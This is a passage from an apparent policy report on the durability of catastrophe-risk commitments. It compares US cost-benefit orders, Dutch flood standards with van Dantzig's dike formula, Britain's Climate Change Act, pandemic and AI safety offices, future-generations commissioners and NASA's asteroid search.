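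This is a reasonable case for withdrawing the 2023 circular, but not for everything that followed. None of the reviewers' comments that Blomquist quotes recommends a return to 7%, and Gillingham explicitly opposed returning to the old pair of rates. The objection that benefits were inflated also does not support a ten-for-one rule that leaves benefits out. If the administration had only wanted to correct the inputs, it could have restored the 2003 circular and required every repeal to pass the same test as a new regulation.

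Shapiro's most worrying prediction is that if Republicans repeal regulations without counting the lost benefits, the next administration that favours regulation will have little reason to subject new rules to detailed analysis. The models of repeated bargaining between parties predict the same breakdown. Biden responded to the breach of 2017 by restoring the test and later changing its inputs. Whether a future Democratic president restores it again will be a better measure of the norm's strength than the events of 2025 alone.

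### How much of the rule is left

The duty to analyse has survived, at least on paper. Clinton's order remains in force, and in February 2025 Trump extended its review system to most independent agencies, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. Executive Order 14192 also restored a 2018 agreement on reviewing tax regulations. The duty is still broad enough that people seek exemptions. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports that in November 2026 Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argued that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from this kind of analysis.

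Parts of the review system have weakened. The government usually publishes a list of planned regulations twice a year. It published the spring 2025 list months late and had issued neither of the next two by mid-2026, so the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting — or is it?* (2026) compiled its own inventory. A 2026 list appeared later, but OIRA still had no confirmed head in July, according to the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026). Presidents have reason to keep central review because it gives them control over agencies, but they have less reason to publish analyses that might contradict them.

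The inputs have moved in both directions, after staying fairly stable for the twenty years that the 2003 circular lasted. Presidents of both parties kept the circular, although any of them could have replaced it. Its legal form gave it little protection, so it more likely lasted because each side found it tolerable. It also gave two discount rates, which let each side show a result it liked. A single rate would bind governments more tightly, but a party that disliked the rate would have more reason to replace it. A catastrophe rule faces the same trade-off, and its drafters might do better to accept a middle estimate that both parties can tolerate than to insist on their own best estimate.

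The requirement that benefits justify costs has largely lapsed in practice for repeals. Clinton's order still applies it to changes to existing regulations as well as new ones, but no court will enforce the order directly, and officials who report to the president are unlikely to enforce it against the president's wishes. Judges can still ask whether an agency gave adequate reasons, as the Supreme Court did in *Michigan v. EPA*, but giving adequate reasons is a separate statutory duty.

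Federal agencies had published $973 billion of net savings in regulatory costs by July 2026, according to the American Action Forum's tally. That total leaves out the value of the harm the repealed rules would have prevented, so it cannot show whether the repeals were worthwhile. The Berkeley law professor Dan Farber also disputes the savings themselves, calling the EPA's claims a house of cards in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026). In *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026), he argues that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the rules they repeal.

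### Why guidance is not enough

Many analyses fell short of the rule long before 2025. Lisa Robinson, who has worked on policy analysis for more than forty years, told OMB in 2023 that agencies often ignored the existing guidance. Many analyses of major regulations lacked reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some did not quantify the benefits at all. Possible reasons included lack of data or time, weak enforcement by OMB, and fear of undermining the administration's preferred policy.

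Robinson says "guidance is not enough" because a good document cannot replace trained people, data and money. Analysts have to decide which studies to trust and how to fill gaps in the evidence, often under tight deadlines. She notes that most comments on the draft concerned its wording and few discussed how agencies would carry it out. Only 185 of nearly 4,500 comments were original and substantive. The main regulatory agencies employed fairly few experienced economists even before the Trump administration began to cut staff.

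This matters even more for a rule on catastrophes. Few government economists have experience estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic, and a new government could remove those who do without revoking any guidance. The duty to analyse would remain, but the analyses would be poor, and critics could cite their quality as a reason to ignore them. A government that wanted to protect the rule would therefore need to protect the team that does the analysis as well as the rule's text. The public library of completed analyses that Robinson proposes would also help, because later officials and outside researchers could reuse the work.

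Measuring AWTP is also difficult in practice because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies need OMB's clearance for surveys they run or pay for. Robinson calls this a major barrier to new research on what people would pay for benefits that have no market price. Clearance takes a lot of time and money, and it gives the president's own budget office a chance to delay a survey whose results might support more spending. Robinson also warns that some people may be willing to pay to punish others rather than help them. A survey for the CBA-plus-AWTP rule would have to separate these motives.

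Fraas and colleagues would move some cost-benefit analysis to Congress. The Congressional Budget Office or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, could estimate the effects of major regulations and repeals, or pay independent researchers to do so. Fraas and colleagues accept that this would inform the public but would not make agencies act on the results. Shapiro similarly thinks that cost-benefit analysis of regulations can survive only outside the executive branch. The congressional office that assessed regulations could also assess measures against catastrophic risk.

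## Dutch flood standards and the British Climate Change Act

The American cost-benefit orders govern how agencies assess regulations but do not require the government to build anything. After a flood in 1953, the Netherlands used a cost-benefit calculation to help decide how high to build its dikes. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 put targets for greenhouse gas emissions into law without tying them to a cost-benefit test. Both commitments have lasted through governments of several parties. By December 2026 the Dutch were arguing about how much more to spend on water, while Britain's main opposition party had promised to repeal the Act.

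### Van Dantzig's formula

On 1 February 1953 the sea broke through Dutch dikes in 67 places. The flood killed more than 1,800 people and caused damage of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. The government appointed a group of engineers, the Delta Committee, to prevent another such disaster, and the committee enlisted the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956), written by one of the centre's mathematicians, sets out how to find the best height for a dike.

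Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record at each place. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder studied fifty years of tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam. He found that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given height fell by the same proportion with every extra centimetre, and he saw no sign of a maximum height. This meant that no dike could be completely safe, and somebody had to decide how much protection to pay for.

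Suppose that raising a dike costs *k* per metre and that a flood destroys everything behind it, worth *V*. The yearly chance of a flood, *p*, falls exponentially with height at a rate *a*. The expected loss is *pV* a year, and at a discount rate of *r* all future losses are worth *pV*/*r* today. A little extra height lowers that sum at a rate of *apV*/*r* per metre and costs *k* per metre. It is worth building higher until the two are equal:

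*apV*/*r* = *k*, which gives *p* = *kr*/(*aV*)

Safety should therefore be greater where there is more to lose, and smaller where dikes are expensive or the discount rate is high.

Van Dantzig's most pessimistic inputs were a cost of 42 million guilders per metre, property worth 10 billion guilders, a rate *a* of 2.6 per metre and a discount rate of 2%. The discount rate is low because he subtracted the growth of wealth from the interest rate. These inputs give:

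*p* = (42 million × 0.02) ÷ (2.6 × 10 billion) ≈ 0.000032

That is about 1 in 31,000 a year. The existing dikes could hold back a sea level of 4.25 metres. On the same inputs, the sea had a 1-in-263 chance of exceeding that level in any year, so the dikes would have to be raised by about 1.8 metres. At that height, another centimetre would cost 420,000 guilders and lower expected losses by the same amount. Van Dantzig's full version also allowed for the slow sinking of the land and doubled *V* to account for lives and other things without a market price. It gave a height of 6.73 metres on the pessimistic inputs, but he thought roughly 6 metres would be safe enough.

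Large errors in the formula's inputs have little effect on the dike height it gives. If the property were worth ten times as much, the best flood probability would be ten times lower, but the dike would need only another 89 centimetres. By contrast, a tenfold error in the estimated benefits of Shulman and Thornley's package would change whether it was worth buying at all. The Dutch also had tide measurements, although they had to extrapolate from a few decades of data to floods expected once in tens of thousands of years. Van Dantzig admitted that the pattern was not guaranteed to hold that far.

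He also acknowledged that no measurement could settle some of the inputs. Doubling the material losses of 1953 to account for deaths would value each life lost at about a million guilders. He thought this far too high for a general norm, but any acceptable sum would barely have raised the dikes. He concluded that the responsible authorities should choose the factor by which to multiply material losses, and that part of their decision was already hidden in the choice of uncertain constants. He found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment. Seventy years later, American officials were still disputing what value to place on a life and what interest rate to use.

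### From the calculation to the law

For Central Holland, which includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, the calculated optimum was a flood probability of about 1 in 125,000 a year. In 1960 the Delta Committee instead recommended dikes that could safely withstand a water level with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any year, and it accepted weaker standards where there was less to protect. On van Dantzig's estimates for Hook of Holland, the 1-in-10,000 level is about 80 centimetres lower than the 1-in-125,000 level.

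The gap is smaller than it looks, because a dike built with a margin may hold even when the water rises above its design level. But the method covers only water coming over the top, as TU Delft's *Optimization Example* explains, and dikes can also fail when water seeps underneath them.

The standards were easier to weaken along the rivers, which the 1953 flood had spared. Residents objected to losing old houses and landscapes to dike works, and after a committee reported in 1977, the government relaxed the river standard from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,250. Much of the work was still unfinished in early 1995, when high water forced about 250,000 people from their homes. Parliament passed an emergency law within months to speed up the work, and in 1996 a Flood Defences Act gave the standards legal force nationwide.

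Those standards still rested on the reasoning of 1956, which Eijgenraam revised in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006). Van Dantzig's solution returns a dike to the same flood probability after each round of work. But if the wealth behind the dike grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and the same probability then means twice the expected loss. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) explains that the expected yearly loss should stay within fixed bounds, so the flood probability has to fall as the economy grows. In the example above, a doubling of wealth requires raising the dike by another 27 centimetres. The government's economic research bureau, which published Eijgenraam's paper, announced that the legal standards rested on an incomplete and incorrect method.

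In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making the standards at least ten times stricter everywhere, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. Economists and mathematicians who applied the corrected method found that stricter standards were worth the money in only three regions. Their alternative cost about €7.8 billion less, and the government accepted it in 2012 as a basis for legislation. This is good evidence that a cost-benefit rule can set a maximum as well as a minimum for safety spending, since here it led to less spending than an expert committee had recommended.

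The final standards, in force since January 2017, are meant to ensure that nobody behind the dikes faces more than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood, however little property there is to protect. The standard is stricter where possible damage or large numbers of deaths justify it. Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026) keeps the 2050 deadline for giving everyone this basic protection. Like altruistic willingness to pay, the equal minimum leads to more protection than the cost-benefit test would, but Dutch governments chose the figure without asking citizens what they would pay.

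### A fund and a commissioner

The Delta Act, in force since 2012, created the Delta Fund to help pay for meeting the legal flood standards. The fund is a part of the national budget reserved for flood protection, fresh water and related work, with spending plans that run more than a decade ahead. The Act also gave a legal basis to the Delta Commissioner, an independent official who proposes a programme of work each year. Parliament receives the programme with the budget, so a government that wants to spend less has to do so alongside a public statement of what the country needs.

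Parliament still votes on the fund's money every year and could cut it. But regional water boards, which collect their own taxes, pay half the cost of the joint programme for reinforcing the main dikes, so a change of national government does not put all of the money at risk. The boards are mostly elected and have existed in some form since the Middle Ages.

Governments with different politics have added to the Dutch flood protection system. A coalition of Christian parties and Labour introduced the Delta Act. The centre-right government that completed it relied on the votes of Geert Wilders' populist Party for Freedom. A coalition of the centre-right VVD and Labour then put the new flood standards into law. New Dutch governments usually include at least one party from the previous coalition, so a complete change of government is rarer than in Britain.

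In September 2026 the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for the Netherlands to raise spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that his review calls for new pumps at IJmuiden, which would cost around €2 billion and help protect 4 million people. Verdaas also wants preparations to start on replacing the storm barrier near Rotterdam.

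In its response to the 2027 budget, the province of Groningen noted that the cabinet attached great importance to flood safety but that less money would be available in the longer term (Groninger Krant, *Reactie provincie Groningen op de Miljoenennota 2027*, 2026).

In October the government reordered its infrastructure spending because many structures from the 1950s to the 1970s need replacing (government letter in 1848.nl, *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds*, 2026). A member of parliament then asked about a plan to cut funding for the programme for large waters from 2033 and move €567 million to the repair of concrete structures. In *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering*, the infrastructure minister, Karremans (2026), replied that the country had needed considerably more money for upkeep for years. The programme for large waters restores nature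 and water quality in lakes and estuaries, so the cut affects work that the flood standards do not cover. Dike reinforcement continues throughout the country under the plans for 2027.

### How the Climate Change Act works

Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) describes the British Act's long-term target and the procedure for reaching it. The government must cut net greenhouse gas emissions by at least 100% from their 1990 level by 2050, which means reaching net zero. Until then, it must set *carbon budgets*, which limit total emissions over five years, each 12 years ahead. Ministers must prepare policies that can meet the budgets and explain how those policies will do so.

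The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, advises on the level of each budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers have to respond to its recommendations but may reject them. As leader of the Conservative opposition, David Cameron wanted a committee that could adjust the targets itself, but the Labour government refused and left the final decision to elected ministers.

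Courts can enforce the duty to plan to some extent. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the Conservative government's plan for the sixth carbon budget was unlawful because it gave too little detail, and in May 2024 it also found the revised plan unlawful. Each time, the government had to write a better plan. American courts likewise enforce specific duties more readily than general ones. However, the Climate Change Act does not provide the money needed to carry out a plan.

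The Climate Change Act sets targets rather than a cost-benefit rule. Ministers must consider the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty when they set a carbon budget, but the Act contains no test that measures must pass and no cost limit above which the target is relaxed. The Climate Change Committee puts the net cost of reaching net zero at £116 billion over 25 years, or about 0.2% of GDP. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, estimated in 2025 that 3°C of global warming could make the British economy 8% smaller by the early 2070s.

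These two figures alone do not show that the target would benefit Britain by more than it costs. Britain produces about 1% of global emissions, so if ending them avoided 1% of the damage, Britain would gain about 0.08% of GDP, less than half the cost. This comparison is crude because it ignores timing, cleaner air and any effect on what other countries do. Still, it shows that much of the case for the Act rests on benefits to people abroad, or on other countries making cuts as well.

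### From consensus to a promise of repeal

In October 2008, 465 members of Parliament voted for the Act, including 131 Conservatives. Only five Conservatives voted against it. This consensus grew out of competition for votes. Two Friends of the Earth campaigners had drafted a bill in 2005, and Cameron took up the idea in 2006 to improve the Conservatives' image. A former aide to David Miliband, then Labour's environment secretary, remembers him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against the bill. The parties had no written agreement, so any of them could leave the consensus without giving notice.

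The Act has lasted under eight prime ministers. In 2019 a Conservative government tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero, and two years later another legislated the sixth carbon budget, which requires a 78% cut by about 2035. In 2023 Rishi Sunak weakened some of the policies for reaching net zero but kept the Act.

Rishi Sunak's successor as Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act and offered no replacement. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had introduced the net zero target, called this a "retrograde step". Reform UK, the populist party led by Nigel Farage, was ahead in the polls at the time and had promised to "ditch net-zero". Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes Reform as a major force in British politics.

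The parties had moved far apart by the time of the next carbon budget. Ed Miliband (2026), then energy secretary, proposed a limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, about 87% below the 1990 level. On 23 June 2026 the House of Lords passed a Conservative motion of regret by 61 votes to 60, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The motion did not stop the budget, which the Commons approved the next day by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that all 85 Conservatives and all six Reform members who voted opposed it.

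Self-binding can be used to end a long-term policy as well as to protect one, and Badenoch has since used it to make repeal more certain. On 27 November 2026 she announced that every Conservative candidate at the next election, including sitting members of Parliament, must sign a "candidate covenant" committing them to repeal, or they cannot stand for the party. Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*, quotes her as saying that the covenant would show the public "that we can be trusted".

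The Climate Change Act is safe from repeal in the present Parliament, where Labour had 403 of the 650 seats in June. The next general election is due by August 2029. Since one Parliament cannot bind another, a new majority could repeal the Act with an ordinary bill. The House of Lords could usually delay the bill by about a year, but by convention it does not block a measure the winning party promised in its manifesto.

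Labour's own policy has also shifted. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, made lower prices the government's first priority on energy but said it remained "unshakably committed" to net zero. According to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026), he cut £1 billion from a programme that makes homes warmer and £700 million from hydrogen and carbon capture projects to pay for defence. The budget also seems to cut up to £4.7 billion more from the homes programme. The government did not explicitly weaken any target. A British law that protected only a target for pandemic readiness would leave stockpiles and laboratories open to similar cuts.

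### The case for repeal and the case against

Badenoch argues that Britain cannot reach net zero by 2050 without bankrupting itself, and that its efforts achieve little if other countries do not join in. She accepts that climate change is real and says the country needs to address it. According to the motion in the Lords, the new carbon budget will also make Britain more dependent on intermittent renewable energy, raise energy prices, drive out industry and encourage companies to move their emissions to countries with dirtier energy.

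The claim about bankruptcy is hard to reconcile with a net cost of 0.2% of GDP. That figure is a forecast, but the committee's estimates have fallen as clean technology has become cheaper. The claim about prices is partly right, because climate policies add to energy bills. However, Jim Watson, an energy researcher at University College London, told Carbon Brief that gas prices were the main cause of high bills. Repealing the Act would not by itself remove any levy from bills, because the Act does not prescribe particular policies. A government would have to end those policies separately, and it could end some while keeping the Act.

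The argument about other countries is stronger, since a global problem needs action from most large emitters. But sixty-nine countries now have similar framework laws, up from four in 2008, and New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria explicitly followed the British model. The United States has abandoned its net zero target, but targets elsewhere still cover about three-quarters of global emissions. The worry about companies moving abroad is also fair, because the carbon budgets count emissions produced in Britain and leave out those from making the goods it imports.

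The climate minister Katie White told the Commons that the benefits of continuing towards net zero significantly outweighed those of abandoning it on growth, security and health (Westminster Brief, 2026). The barrister Estelle Dehon argues that repealing the Act without a similar replacement would breach Britain's obligations under climate treaties and human rights law. The trade agreement with the European Union also limits how far Britain can weaken climate protection. These obligations might discourage repeal, but Parliament could still pass it.

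Repealing the Climate Change Act would mainly remove the duty to plan twelve years ahead and the committee that reports on whether the plans are working. Companies that build power lines or factories would then know less about what later governments intended. Changing the target would be a more precise remedy than repeal for someone who thinks the 2050 date is wrong. The Act allows ministers to amend the target if climate science or international policy changes significantly, as long as they obtain the committee's advice and both Houses of Parliament agree.

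### Why the Act is more exposed

The table compares the two commitments with Shulman and Thornley's American package on five points that could affect how easily a new government abandons them.

| | Dutch flood standards | Climate Change Act | Shulman and Thornley's package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, partly through a separate water tax | Taxpayers and energy customers | Federal taxpayers |
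| Remembered disaster | The flood of 1953 and the evacuation of 1995 | None on that scale in Britain | Covid, but nothing comparable for AI |
| Where the benefits fall | Almost all at home | Mostly abroad | Mostly abroad, though the share at home can justify the cost |
| What the money leaves behind | Dikes and barriers that last for decades | Wind farms and power lines, with much work still to do | Some equipment, but many services that need money every year |
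| Agreement between parties in 2026 | Broad on the standards, less clear on future spending | Gone | None yet |

Visible costs alone do not seem to turn voters against a policy. Dutch households get a separate bill for the water tax, but the dikes protect the people who pay it. British households pay for climate policy through their energy bills, and most of the people who gain live in other countries or have not been born. Catastrophe spending is somewhere between these cases, because it protects the people who pay for it but they cannot see it working.

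Memory of a disaster also seems to sustain support for a policy better when the disaster has an obvious local remedy. After the 1953 flood, anyone could see which dikes had broken. A heatwave may remind people of climate change, but a British emissions cut will not noticeably cool the next one. White spoke in the Commons on a day the Met Office had confirmed as the hottest June day on record, and no Conservative voted with her.

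Physical works also protect a policy, because a dike continues to hold back the sea, at least for some years, under a government that dislikes spending on dikes, and demolishing it would save nothing. California's mobile hospitals, by contrast, needed constant upkeep. Much of what the Climate Change Act requires has yet to be done, so a government that repealed it now would avoid some future costs. The Dutch commitment could become more vulnerable for the same reason if meeting the standards requires doubling water spending.

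These two cases cannot show which of the five differences matters most, because all five make the Dutch standards more secure than the Act. The parties' agreement may also be a result of the other four. The Netherlands further differs from Britain in having coalition governments, centuries-old water boards and a large part of its territory below sea level. Both commitments were chosen because they lasted, so the comparison leaves out any similar ones that governments quickly dropped.

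The dikes also do not prove that a cost-benefit formula makes a policy last. The Dutch built dikes for centuries before anyone wrote down such a formula, and the Delta Committee departed from its own calculation. The American orders are also based on cost-benefit analysis, which did not protect them in 2025.

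## Catastrophe offices and programmes that rest on no spending rule

The Dutch standards and the American orders both rely on a calculation, but most catastrophe policy does not. A president sets up an office after an outbreak, or a parliament appoints a commissioner to speak for future generations, and governments then decide in each budget how much to give them. How long these bodies last gives some idea of what a spending rule would have to improve on.

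### How often agencies end

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. Political scientists had previously assumed that government agencies almost never end. The article gives the share as 62%, but it is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports. The count includes some reorganisations, because Lewis also treated an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed.

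A *hazard rate* is the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Lewis recorded 251 endings in 6,477 agency-years, or about 4% a year. If 100 agencies face a steady hazard of 4%, 96 remain after one year and 72 after eight (0.96⁸ ≈ 0.72). Lewis found that the hazard is about 67% higher when the president belongs to a different party from the one in office when the agency was created. That would raise a 4% hazard to 6.7%, leaving 57 of the 100 agencies after eight years. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Halving the 6.7% hazard leaves 76 agencies after eight years, so a statute roughly cancels the effect of a president from a different party.

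A complete change of government is more dangerous for an agency. Lewis's coefficients imply that if one party controlled both Congress and the White House when an agency was created, its hazard of termination is about 2.8 times as high once the other party controls both. Having its own line in the budget made no clear difference.

*Political Learning from Rare Events*, which uses data on American agencies from the same period, finds that the risk of an agency being ended does not simply fall as the agency gets older. Its explanation is that politicians end an agency only after they have learned about it.

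In Britain, by contrast, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) find that a change of governing party does not affect an arm's-length agency's risk of being abolished, and that agencies meant to make regulation credible last longer than others. But *The Politics of Agency Death*, which covers executive agencies from 1989 to 2012, finds that ministers tend to abolish agencies their predecessors created. Both can be true because a new minister often comes from the same party as the last one. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be abolished than those that met them, which suggests that good performance would not have saved a pandemic office.

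### Programmes and laws

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found that it was common both for programmes to end and for Congress to restructure them. Congress was most likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, programmes that survive for about ten years become harder to change, partly because interest groups and officials have had time to build support for them.

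Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, reports that laws too are most likely to be repealed within ten years of passage and much less likely afterwards. Even then repeal is difficult. In sixty years of bills, repeals were less likely to pass either chamber of Congress than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. They succeed mostly when a united party takes over Congress after a long time out of power. But Ragusa points out that Congress can also undo a law by refusing to fund it, so a count of repeals understates how often policy changes.

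Having both parties help write a law may not make it last, though reformers often hope it will. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) finds that significant American laws are less durable when diverse coalitions write them than when a strong, unified coalition does, because a unified coalition can build in protection for what it wants. The paper measures durability by whether Congress later amends a law, and an amendment may strengthen it. A summary of Maltzman and Shipan's later project on Grantome adds that laws last longer when they are less divisive and less complex. For catastrophe policy, this favours a short law that both parties like over a long one in which each side has won some clauses.

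### The White House pandemic offices

In 2016, after a slow response to Ebola in West Africa, President Obama's National Security Council (NSC) created a directorate for global health security and biodefence. The Trump administration dissolved it in spring 2018 and moved its work into other directorates. Officials defended the change as streamlining. President Biden restored the directorate in 2021. None of these steps needed a vote in Congress.

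Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute in December 2022, with support from both parties. MeriTalk reported that the White House described the office as permanent. Its first director, the retired general and physician Paul Friedrichs, started in August 2023, according to AABB (2023). Counts of its peak staff range from 15 to just over 20.

More than half of the White House pandemic office's 18 staff were due to leave as Biden's term ended, according to Political Wire's *White House Pandemic Office Loses Half Its Staff* (2025). Political appointees normally leave at a handover, but this time nobody replaced them. Nikki Romanik, the office's former deputy director, writes in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that the new administration inherited six staff, all of whom had left by the end of June 2025. Gerald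 Parker, a biosecurity expert, had joined the National Security Council, although several outlets had named him as the office's new director. He resigned in July.

Romanik, who has an obvious interest in defending the office, says the administration is ignoring a legal duty to maintain it. O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, sees the record differently. In *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, he accuses the Biden administration of underfunding and mismanaging preparedness, and credits Trump with ordering the NSC to strengthen biosecurity on his first day back in office. As his criticism suggests, a fully staffed office does not guarantee a full stockpile, but that does not explain why the office stood empty for months.

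The White House's pandemic preparedness office had two employees by July 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run it as "an army of one" (*The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*). KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Sara Brenner as director. Outsiders have had little leverage. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) could only file records requests, and in September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore White House capacity.

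The statute kept the office in existence but did not keep it staffed. In Lewis's terms it never ended, so a study of terminations would count it as a success. Congress had also not tied the office's budget to any estimate of the risk, so critics could say that two people were too few but lacked the agreed figure that a spending rule would have supplied.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

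In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the yearly defence bill. Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored it. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and sets no minimum number of deaths. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risks for the next thirty years, add a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans and test that strategy in an exercise.

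The first assessment was due within a year, but RAND, the research organisation that carried it out for the department, published it in October 2024, ten months late. It covered pandemics, nuclear war, AI, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade.

The Act requires officials to study and plan but does not require the government to buy anything, so an administration could comply fully and still cancel its vaccine contracts. The next full assessment is not due for ten years, so opponents have little reason to repeal the law and supporters have few occasions to use it. The Act could still be a good foundation for a spending rule, because such a rule needs regular official risk estimates. These would have to be made more than once a decade and include numbers that analysts could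 use in a cost-benefit calculation.

### American AI policy in 2025

Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, arguing that it held back innovation. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

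The US AI Safety Institute, by contrast, survived the order's revocation. The Commerce Department had set it up in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an old agency with its own statutory powers and budget. The institute tested new models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and took on new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad.

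People who cared about the institute's original purpose could reasonably call this either a defeat or a narrow escape. The institute kept a technical function that the new administration also valued and that AI companies were willing to cooperate with. It would have had much less to fall back on if Biden's order had been the only authority for its work.

### Commissioners for future generations

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. Shoham could demand information from ministries and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice could delay the bill. Members of the Knesset came to resent the commission's cost and interference. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, they appointed no successor, and in 2010 they abolished the post. Tommy Lapid, the main sponsor of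 the law that created the commission, had led a small party that lost all its seats in the 2006 election.

Hungary's first Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, the lawyer Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008 with the power to investigate environmental harm. Two years later Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution. In January 2012 the new system merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office, where the advocate for future generations became a deputy and lost the independence of running a separate institution.

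Wales has so far kept its commissioner for future generations, who has advised public bodies and reviewed their progress since 2016. An Act of 2015 requires those bodies to consider future generations, and they must publish their reasons if they do not follow one of the commissioner's recommendations. The commissioner serves for seven years, longer than a term of the Welsh parliament, but cannot block a law or a budget. Politicians therefore have less reason to abolish the office than the Knesset had. Labour led the Welsh government throughout the office's first ten years, so its survival is weak evidence of how it would fare after a change of government.

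The longtermists Tyler John and William MacAskill propose stronger bodies than these in *The Long View* (2021), edited by Cargill and John. They suggest citizens' assemblies on the future and a legislative chamber for future generations. Such a chamber could do more than the Welsh commissioner. But Israel's experience suggests that legislators may turn against a body that can slow them down, so the chamber would probably need constitutional protection from the start.

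### Looking for asteroids

NASA's search for dangerous asteroids has lasted much longer, continuing through five changes of party in the White House. In 1998, prompted by Congress, the agency set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal only slightly late. In 2005 Congress added a target of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

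The programme has several advantages that pandemic offices lack. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found, so members of Congress see results even if nothing hits the Earth. The discoveries also interest scientists for reasons unrelated to impact risk. NASA centres and contractors gain from the work, and their support gives the programme some of what Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment. Neither party has made opposition to asteroid detection part of its identity.

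The asteroid search has lasted, but it has not had enough money. NASA missed the 2020 deadline, having found fewer than half of the 140-metre objects, partly because it lacked a dedicated space telescope. The search also addresses one of the smaller risks. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about 1 in a million, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. A government that keeps the programmes whose supporters are most content may therefore keep spending on the wrong risks. The CBA-plus-AWTP rule is meant to prevent this by ranking measures according to what they achieve.

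### How these bodies compare

| Body | Legal form | Source of money | Likely defenders | Party association | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSC health directorate | President's decision | White House staff budget | Health security experts | Democratic | Dissolved 2018, restored 2021, empty by July 2025 |
| Pandemic office | Statute | Yearly vote | Health security experts | Both at first, then Biden | Empty from mid-2025, two staff in July 2026 |
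| 2022 risk Act | Statute | No fund of its own | Few | Both | Still law, first assessment published |
| AI order | Executive order | No fund of its own | AI safety groups | Democratic | Revoked 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Department's decision | Parent agency's yearly budget | AI companies and researchers | Democratic at first | New name and mission |
| Israeli commission | Statute | Parliament's budget | Few | One small party | Vacant 2006, abolished 2010 |
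| Hungarian commissioner | Statute | Yearly vote | Environmental groups | Weak | Demoted 2012 |
| Welsh commissioner | Statute | Welsh government | Campaigners and some public bodies | Labour | Still in place |
| Asteroid search | Agency programme with targets in statute | NASA's yearly budget | Astronomers and contractors | None | Running since 1998 |

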